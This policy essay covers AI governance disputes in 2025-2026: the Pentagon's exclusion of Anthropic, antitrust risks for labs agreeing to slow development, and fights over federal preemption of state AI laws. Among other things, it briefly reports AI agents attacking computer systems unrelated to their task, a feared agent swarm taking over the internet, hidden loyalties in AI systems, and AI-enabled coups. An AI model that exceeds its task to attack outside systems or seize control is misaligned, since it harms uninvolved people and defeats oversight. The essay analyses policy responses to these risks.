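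FIRE et al. present Anthropic mainly as a speaker that the state is bullying, and say little about the company's own power. Anthropic and Lin argue more narrowly that the Pentagon may take its business elsewhere but may not punish a company for saying no. This leaves each side free to leave, which works well if leaving is easy. But a government that could not replace its only supplier would have to accept the supplier's terms or use force.

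Anthropic's two limits also bear on the danger of AI-enabled coups, since mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers could both help a president seize power. Amodei gave a related reason in a January essay, calling for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism." However, he was also defending his company's side in a negotiation. Nothing in Lin's order suggests that the Pentagon was planning a coup or mass surveillance.

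Forethought hoped that suppliers' contracts would offer some protection, and in a narrow sense they did, since Anthropic never accepted the new clause. But the Pentagon then replaced Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its right to exclude the company. Anthropic had told the court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, so other developers now know what a refusal may cost them. A contract therefore protects the public only if the supplier is willing to bear that cost and the government cannot easily find another supplier.

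*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defense bill in Congress would stop the Pentagon from declaring a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. This would make it safer for a company to refuse, but the Pentagon could still buy from one that agreed.

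## Whether AI companies should be allowed to slow down together

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms on its own, though with serious consequences. But a frontier lab that slowed its research alone for safety might achieve nothing, because its rivals could overtake it and release the same dangerous models. Many AI safety researchers therefore want the labs to slow down together. Such an agreement looks like a cartel to an antitrust lawyer, because competitors would be agreeing to offer their customers less.

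AI safety researchers see the race between AI labs as a cause of the danger from AI, while competition scholars see that rivalry as the public's main protection against the labs and want more of it.

### From the July letter to the lawsuit

In July 2026 employees of the frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By mid-September 1,386 people had signed it, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that labs might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

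Some signatories added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. His suggestion is legally much riskier than the letter's request to the government.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on September 12 that the labs now had to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

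Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if other labs did not. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between labs would be "legally challenging." He wanted the government to mediate, and thought certain safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which is official permission for conduct the law might otherwise forbid.

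Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match the pledge on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not hold off until Congress passed a law or the labs got an antitrust waiver. A day later, Stan adds, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

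On September 18, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade." Almost every contract restrains trade a little, since a farmer who promises wheat to one mill can't sell it to another. Courts therefore read the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

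Judges treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, meaning illegal by their nature. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit production. A plaintiff who proves such an agreement does not have to show that the companies dominate a market, and the companies cannot defend themselves by saying that their prices were fair or their motives good.

For most other agreements, judges use the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit. These cases are slow and expensive, and plaintiffs rarely win them, so the choice between the two tests often decides the outcome.

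A limit on output usually concerns a quantity. If oil companies agree to pump 10% less, for example, the price of oil rises. AI subscribers pay for a product that they expect to improve every few months, so if an agreement slows the improvement, they get less for the same money, much as if the price had gone up. Suppose competition would have produced a better model in six months and an agreement stretches this to 12. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription then pays $120 for the older model during the extra six months. The damage would be some part of that $120, and antitrust law lets plaintiffs collect three times their damages.

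Enforcers have used this theory before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued America's four largest carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required.

In both cases the agreement made the product dirtier, whereas the AI companies say that theirs would make AI safer. This difference may not help them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that defendants may not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Amodei comes close to that argument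 when he writes in his essay that a race "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute.

The labs would do better to argue that an agreement would improve their products. For example, a hospital might buy more AI if it trusted the models, and common tests could create that trust. This argument works for shared safety testing, but it is harder to make for an agreement meant only to delay everyone's next model.

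### The complaint and its weak points

The plaintiffs in *Buist* built their case almost entirely from public statements and have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public," and treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They ask for triple damages and an order to stop the coordination.

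They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating and knew it was legally risky. If a court accepted this argument, executives would learn to avoid raising legal doubts in public, and the public would know less about what the labs were discussing.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' fears are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt their rivals.

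The complaint's main weakness is the alleged agreement. Section 1 does not forbid a company from copying a rival's decision, and since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling plaintiffs have had to offer facts that make an actual agreement plausible. The clearest promise that Altman matched concerned evaluators, who don't necessarily slow anything down. Nobody has announced how much the labs would slow down, with which models or for how long. Lehane's statement is better evidence because he described work already under way between labs, but that work could be joint testing. The public evidence against SpaceXAI seems especially weak. Musk replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right" (quoted in Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*), and Lehane did not name SpaceXAI among OpenAI's partners.

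The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. They sued six days after Amodei's essay, when a slowdown would hardly have had time to affect anyone's subscription, and Amodei expected progress to "still seem fast." To calculate damages, an expert would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement.

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the court had not certified a class by October 3. The four plaintiffs therefore could not yet sue on behalf of all subscribers, and subscribers had nothing to claim.

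Even if the case fails, it may discourage AI companies from coordinating. Their lawyers have to consider the possibility of triple damages for millions of subscribers, and the easiest way to avoid that risk is not to talk to competitors at all.

### A race between two companies

An invented example can explain why the labs say they can't slow down alone, and why antitrust lawyers don't trust them to slow down together. Companies A and B have equally good models, and each can race or slow down. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

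| | B races | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 4, 4 | 8, 1 |
| A slows down | 1, 8 | 6, 6 |

If B races, A earns 4 by racing and 1 by slowing down. If B slows down, A earns 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down. A therefore earns more by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 6 each by slowing down together.

Companies that slow down together make extra profit because they spend less on training and can charge for their existing models for longer, not because AI becomes safer. Whether the public gains depends on how much harm the slowdown prevents. Suppose customers gain $30 billion if the companies race and $20 billion if they slow down, and a disaster would cost the public $1,000 billion. The next table shows the public's expected gain, in billions, under two assumptions about the danger.

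| | Chance of disaster, racing | Chance of disaster, slowing down | Public's gain, racing | Public's gain, slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2% | 0.5% | 30 − 20 = 10 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| Low risk | 0.5% | 0.25% | 30 − 5 = 25 | 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 |

The slowdown makes the public $5 billion better off if the risk is high and $7.5 billion worse off if it is low. That loss is larger than the $4 billion the two companies gain. The companies earn $6 billion each in both cases, so the public can't judge how high the risk is from their willingness to sign an agreement.

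The slowdown costs customers $10 billion, so it is worthwhile for the public only if it lowers the chance of an AI disaster by more than one percentage point. Nobody can measure that chance so precisely.

A competition scholar can therefore believe that Amodei is sincere and still oppose him. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." An AI safety researcher would take this as a reason to think companies might actually follow the plan, while an antitrust lawyer would see it as a description of what cartel members want.

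The example assumes that nobody rewards a company for being careful. Amodei says that job candidates, and sometimes customers, do reward it, and he calls the result a "race to the top." If the reward were large enough that a company slowing down alone earned 5 instead of 1, A would do better to slow down while B raced. At least one company would then be careful without an agreement, although the other would still race. Amodei's case for a waiver is therefore weaker the more weight he puts on the race to the top.

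### What the labs can do without an exemption

Labs can already cooperate on much safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint tests, reports of accidents and near misses, shared safety methods and shared computing power. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead also lists an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold, which is legally much riskier because it limits what the companies make.

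Felstead worries that labs avoid even useful cooperation because they are unsure what the law allows. In 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left labs with less official guidance. Anthropic asked for new guidance that year. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that his staff discussed the balance between a strong AI industry and unlawful collaboration "every single day," according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

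A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a plan, in which officials say whether they currently intend to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A law on joint research, first passed in 1984, offers further protection. Judges must apply the rule of reason to the ventures it covers, and partners who notify the government in time would pay only their opponents' actual losses if they lost a lawsuit, instead of three times as much. But the law mostly excludes agreements that restrict the partners' own separate research, so it suits a shared testing program far better than a slowdown.

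Most antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, thought that such routes were enough, or would be with more guidance. Virtually none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes their answers anonymously. One pointed to a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if agencies could accept less competition in return for safety, they would soon accept it for other political goals. A third thought that the developers had shown that they would not keep the public safe on their own, and concluded that the government should regulate them in advance.

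Guidance does not stop customers from suing, which matters a great deal after *Buist*. In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells a company only what the department itself plans to do. The labs would need Congress to protect them from private lawsuits over a slowdown.

An American exemption would also not bind other countries. Constantin notes that the labs would have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver, and the carmakers' fine shows that the European Commission will punish competitors for agreeing to hold back a technology.

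Daniel Hanley, who co-wrote the Open Markets Institute's 2024 report on Big Tech and AI, and Arnav Rao take the neo-Brandeisian side. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." Instead of an exemption, they propose structuring safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington." They evidently distrust the present administration as well as the companies, which makes it harder to say who should supervise the talks in the meantime.

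### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the race between labs is dangerous, but he does not want the labs to manage it. He believes Amodei is sincere. He also notes that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and has not let its fears delay the sale.

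Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the law requires it and have the threat of huge fines behind them, whereas an evaluator whom Anthropic invites has no such power. He adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earn much less will be tempted to apply. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts.

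The evaluators can still be useful. Forethought wants outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties in AI systems, and people who work inside a lab every day are more likely to find them than people who see only the finished model. But the evaluators can protect the public only if they are allowed to report what they find and the lab can't remove them for doing so.

The Trump administration has attacked the idea of pacing on other grounds. According to Grech, President Trump said that pacing would give China an advantage and called the premise a "sick conspiracy." David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had already objected in August to a regulatory agency for AI. Fortune (2026) reports that he called it "a DMV for AI," after the offices where Americans wait for driving licenses, and said that models would queue for approval while China went ahead.

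Sacks and others also suspect the labs of using safety to get rid of competitors. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that labs with closed models stand to gain if officials scrutinize open ones. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, compares this to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

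Anthropic answers that its proposals burden the leaders and spare smaller rivals. In a post archived by The Code, the company says the California safety law it supported exempts companies below $500 million, and that it would slow only the very best models while others catch up. If the rules worked that way, they would do little to help a monopolist. They would also reduce the danger Forethought fears most, that one project gets far ahead of the rest. Rules on open-weight models would have the opposite effect, because they restrict the cheapest alternative to the leaders' products. Anthropic's proposals should therefore be judged separately, even though the company's motives are much the same for all of them.

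The administration did agree to some oversight. On September 29 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Amodei says supported steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Six companies have since promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Those promises do not cover how fast the companies work.

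### A law instead of an agreement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned from talks between labs to legislation. His November outline would require risk assessments, outside tests and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The government would be able to block risky training, but Amodei still opposes a general pause. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for harm even if it has followed the law.

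A law can slow the race without any agreement between competitors. Suppose, in the invented example, that the government fines a company $5 billion for racing. If B slows down, A earns $3 billion by racing and $6 billion by slowing down. If B races, A loses $1 billion by racing and earns $1 billion by slowing down. A does better by slowing down whatever B does, so the companies don't need to talk to each other and neither needs a waiver. The fine also provides the enforcement that Karpf says voluntary evaluations lack.

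The law still leaves the companies' motives in question. The two companies earn 6 each instead of 4, so they have a reason to lobby for the fine even if the risk is low. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture." This is a reasonable warning, but to support the charge Sacks would need to show that the proposed rules protect the labs from competition. The clauses on state law and liability are evidence against capture, since companies that write their own rules usually ask to be shielded from both.

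Some AI safety researchers think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz supports much of the proposal but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate," and thinks Anthropic's race to lead makes others race too.

OpenAI returned to the idea of an agreement on November 30, when Altman and Greg Brockman, another of its leaders, proposed that labs jointly limit how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Labs could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

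OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by their perplexity, which reflects how well they predict text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of four, and a lower number is better. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A lab could keep a model's perplexity within a limit while making the model more powerful through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions.

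This proposal looks the most like a limit on output, because the labs would agree on the highest quality that any of them may sell. A more precise measure would make the limit more useful for safety but also easier for a plaintiff to describe to a jury. If Congress or an agency adopted the same limit, the legal problem would largely disappear.

### Features that separate a safety agreement from a cartel

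The companies' profits are the same whether the risk is high or low, so a judge or legislator has to look at how an agreement works.

**Public rules.** The labs should publish the limit, the danger it is meant to prevent and the evidence that it works, so that outsiders can argue that the risk is lower than the labs claim. Outsiders cannot check a vague promise to "pace the frontier". Publishing the rules would not by itself prevent an antitrust suit, since the plaintiffs in *Buist* allege an agreement that the companies made publicly.

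If a government agency brings the labs together to agree on a slowdown, it can hear from customers and small developers, who would have no seat at a private meeting, and can punish a lab that cheats. This protects the public only if others can check the agency's power. In June the Commerce Department cut off access to two of Anthropic's models with a letter that gave no reasons. An official who can slow every lab can also exempt a favored one, which would put that lab far ahead. The agency should therefore have to publish its orders and defend them in court.

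If the danger comes from AI that improves itself, an agreement to slow down should cover only that kind of AI, and not prices, customers or ordinary products. Labs that still compete on price have less to gain from a slowdown. Smaller developers and open-weight models should face limits only when they are equally dangerous.

One reason to give a slowdown an end date is that better safety methods could make a justified limit harmful. In the invented example, the same slowdown helps the public when racing carries a 2% chance of disaster and hurts it when the chance is 0.5%. Amodei hoped that a slowdown would give safety research another year or two. If the limit expired after that time, the labs would have to prove that the danger remained to extend it, and people with no stake in the labs' profits should decide whether they had done so.

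## Shared causes: the campaign against federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress has not passed the law Amodei wants, and most American rules on AI come from the states. Between 2016 and mid-2025, 43 states enacted 131 AI regulations, according to Stanford researchers cited by The Markup (2025). Technology companies and Republican leaders have tried several times to stop such laws through preemption, a federal measure that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject.

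Federal attempts to preempt state AI laws united groups from all four communities, including some that had taken opposite sides on the 2023 pause letter. All wanted to keep states free to regulate AI, but they had different state laws in mind.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to their budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing nearly all their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version would have required states that wanted a share of a $42 billion broadband program to stop enforcing those laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

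Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, negotiated a softer version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed it. The new version would have lasted five years and exempted state laws on matters such as children's online safety. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

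On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. PBS reports that he thought the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support.

### Who opposed it, and why

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organized the broadest letter against the moratorium, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signers included two AI ethics organizations, Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. The letter reflects their concerns when it defends state laws that prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and "ensure recourse when automated systems harm individuals."

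The American Economic Liberties Project and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which both campaign against monopolies, also signed. Emily Peterson-Cassin, who directs Demand Progress's work on corporate power, called the moratorium "a dangerous giveaway to Big Tech CEOs," according to Common Dreams.

Two signers work on democracy and civil liberties: the Brennan Center for Justice, mainly in the United States, and Access Now, around the world. The letter points out that state laws had gone through hearings and public debate. Another signer, the Consumer Federation of America, called the ban "undemocratic and unprecedented" in its *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025).

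The AI safety groups in the campaign were Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Encode also had ties to AI ethics, because it began in 2020 as a student campaign against the use of algorithms in bail decisions. It later took up catastrophic risks. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, later said that preemption would stop states "from addressing emerging AI harms in an era of fast-moving technology."

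The letter addressed concerns of all these groups, listing harms that ranged from rents set by algorithms to biological weapons. The signers admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill. AI Now, the Open Markets Institute and Freedom House did not sign, but that does not mean they supported the moratorium. Freedom House mostly compares countries, so it probably had less reason to join a dispute between Congress and the states.

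These groups had little influence over a Republican Senate. Opposition from 17 Republican governors, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the National Association of Evangelicals probably mattered more. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri gave a reason unrelated to AI or large companies when he said, in an interview excerpted by Tech Oversight (2025), that he would want states to try different rules "as a matter of federalism."

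### The case for one set of rules

Supporters of preemption argue that a company cannot reasonably follow fifty sets of rules. A January 2026 Justice Department memo quotes President Trump's warning of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would be hardest on startups.

In a hypothetical example, following one state's AI rules costs a company $100,000 a year, so following fifty states' rules would cost $5 million. That is half of a startup's $10 million revenue, but only 0.005% of a large company's $100 billion revenue. People who worry about monopoly therefore have a good reason to want a single national standard.

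A large state can also make rules for the whole country, because developers rarely build a separate model for each state. Texans, for example, use models affected by California's laws but cannot vote for its legislators.

Both arguments support a federal law that replaces state laws better than they support a moratorium, which would have replaced them with nothing. The argument about startups is also weaker when applied to laws on frontier models, because their main duties fall on the largest developers. In *The Night Before Preemption*, a commentary on the industry's later campaign, Leicht credits the industry's main political fund with recognizing the need for a federal framework but criticizes it for not proposing any text.

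The Trump administration also objects to what some state laws require. In April 2026 Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, accused states of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology," according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Dhillon was objecting to Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the kind of law AI ethics groups value most. AI safety groups could have accepted the loss of such laws in return for strong federal rules on frontier models, but they continued to oppose preemption.

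### An executive order and the courts

In November 2025 Republicans tried to revive preemption, and opponents feared they would attach it to the annual defense bill. Demand Progress gathered more than 250 organizations against preemption, and the effort failed again. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

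Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had signed the May letter, replied that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the dispute through the next year. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress.

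The effort to override state AI laws came closest to success in Colorado, where Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act and the Justice Department joined the case. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a law based mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The case probably added to the pressure to replace the act, although the governor had doubted it since he signed it.

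In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its law.

Companies have done worse when states defended their laws. A federal judge refused to suspend a California law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data, and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In September another judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on software that undresses people in pictures, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling therefore does little to settle whether the ban is constitutional.

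### The midterms

Both sides also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants one national framework that overrides state rules, according to The Next Web (2026). Its main opponents were funds linked to Public First, a group Anthropic supports. Those funds had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic."

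The campaign against preemption now depends partly on money from a frontier lab, which could change its position when its interests change. This should trouble those who oppose preemption because they distrust large companies.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary in June after Leading the Future campaigned against him. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state senate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November. Public First called this "a crushing blow," but Republicans lost almost everywhere that day. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim,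 2026) concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

Hashim still thinks strong federal legislation is now much more likely. The morning after the election, he estimated that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would need 67 and 290 to override a presidential veto, so any new law will probably require Trump's consent. The Cato Institute, which had supported Anthropic against the Pentagon, sees the new Congress as an opportunity for light regulation (Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

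### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The alliance was different in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over disasters. Its three sponsors were Encode, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against corporate concentration.

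Most large AI companies opposed the bill. So did Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which feared that it would harm open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a "false sense of security."

Mozilla later signed the May 2025 letter. It thus defended California's freedom to pass laws like the one it had opposed.

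Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Scott Wiener. The new bill left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits and new liability for disasters. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked California to accept companies' compliance with European or federal arrangements instead, and several industry associations objected to the bill.

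In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The final law omits the legislature's proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm.

| Provision | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Whom it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Yes | Yes | AI safety researchers |
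| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | AI safety researchers and state officials |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who manage serious safety risks | None | All four communities |
| Public compute | A plan for a state cluster, CalCompute, if the legislature funds it | None | Competition scholars and universities |

AI safety groups got the most from these laws. Economic Security California Action, which wanted CalCompute, got only a plan without money.

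AI ethics groups got very little. Neither law helps tenants rejected by software or workers fired by it. AI Now also distrusts rules that let companies evaluate their own products, as requiring a published safety plan largely does. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline people. The veto and Colorado's retreat suggest that defeating the moratorium did more for AI safety laws than for the laws AI ethics groups wanted. States could still pass both kinds, but they often chose not to pass the second.

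### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower protection has the widest appeal, because every community relies on people inside companies to tell outsiders what happens there. Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper, which fits Whittaker's complaint that companies punish dissent. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking labs not to retaliate against people who raise concerns about risk. Antitrust enforcers need insiders because companies rarely put illegal agreements in writing where outsiders can see them.

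The communities can support such a law without agreeing on what they expect an employee to reveal, but its details determine whom it protects. SB 53 specially protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department, or a contractor who labels data, would have to rely on more general laws. The federal draft that two House members published in June 2026 would have covered contractors and employees who report AI violations.

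### Two statements with unlikely signers

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that such AI is safe. Signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

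The statement's introduction mentions lost jobs, lost civil liberties, national security and extinction, so someone could sign out of concern about just one of them. It doesn't say who would enforce the ban. Signers who distrust the federal government might reject any agency strong enough to enforce it.

The statement of November 18, 2026, organized by the Center for AI Safety, has a much narrower target. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Both groups can agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings, but a safety researcher would want the company to slow down, while an accelerationist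 would want it to stop asking for regulation.

Both statements attracted attention by leaving out something the signers would have argued over. The 2025 statement does not name a culprit, and the 2026 statement does not depend on the signers agreeing on a remedy.

### From blocking to building

The federal draft of June 2026 tested whether the alliance against preemption would hold together when preemption came with attractive safety rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and undergo audits twice a year. They took much of this from state laws and added audits, which SB 53 lacks. In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

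Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Carson complained that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a ceiling. AI safety groups thus opposed a draft that would have given them more than California had. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no," according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

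In July the sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, after the elections, Trahan proposed "floor preemption," under which stricter state laws would survive. These changes are the best evidence that the alliance can shape a law as well as stop one, though the Democrats' victory may explain Trahan's proposal better than the campaign does.

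The allies have also not had to decide what makes a state law stricter than a federal floor. If a state replaced audits with a ban on certain uses of AI, AI Now might consider the law stronger, while an AI safety researcher might consider it weaker.

On November 12, 2026, online safety and consumer groups sued five AI companies to halt further development (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). Two months earlier, the consumers in *Buist* had sued four companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

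### Whether shared demands would hinder a takeover

Defending state laws could make an AI-enabled coup somewhat harder, though the campaign was about other dangers. If only federal officials could enforce AI rules, a president who controlled those officials could protect a friendly lab. The June draft left state attorneys general a role, but the federal government could have stopped a state's lawsuit by filing its own. Under SB 53, California can act against a developer without federal permission.

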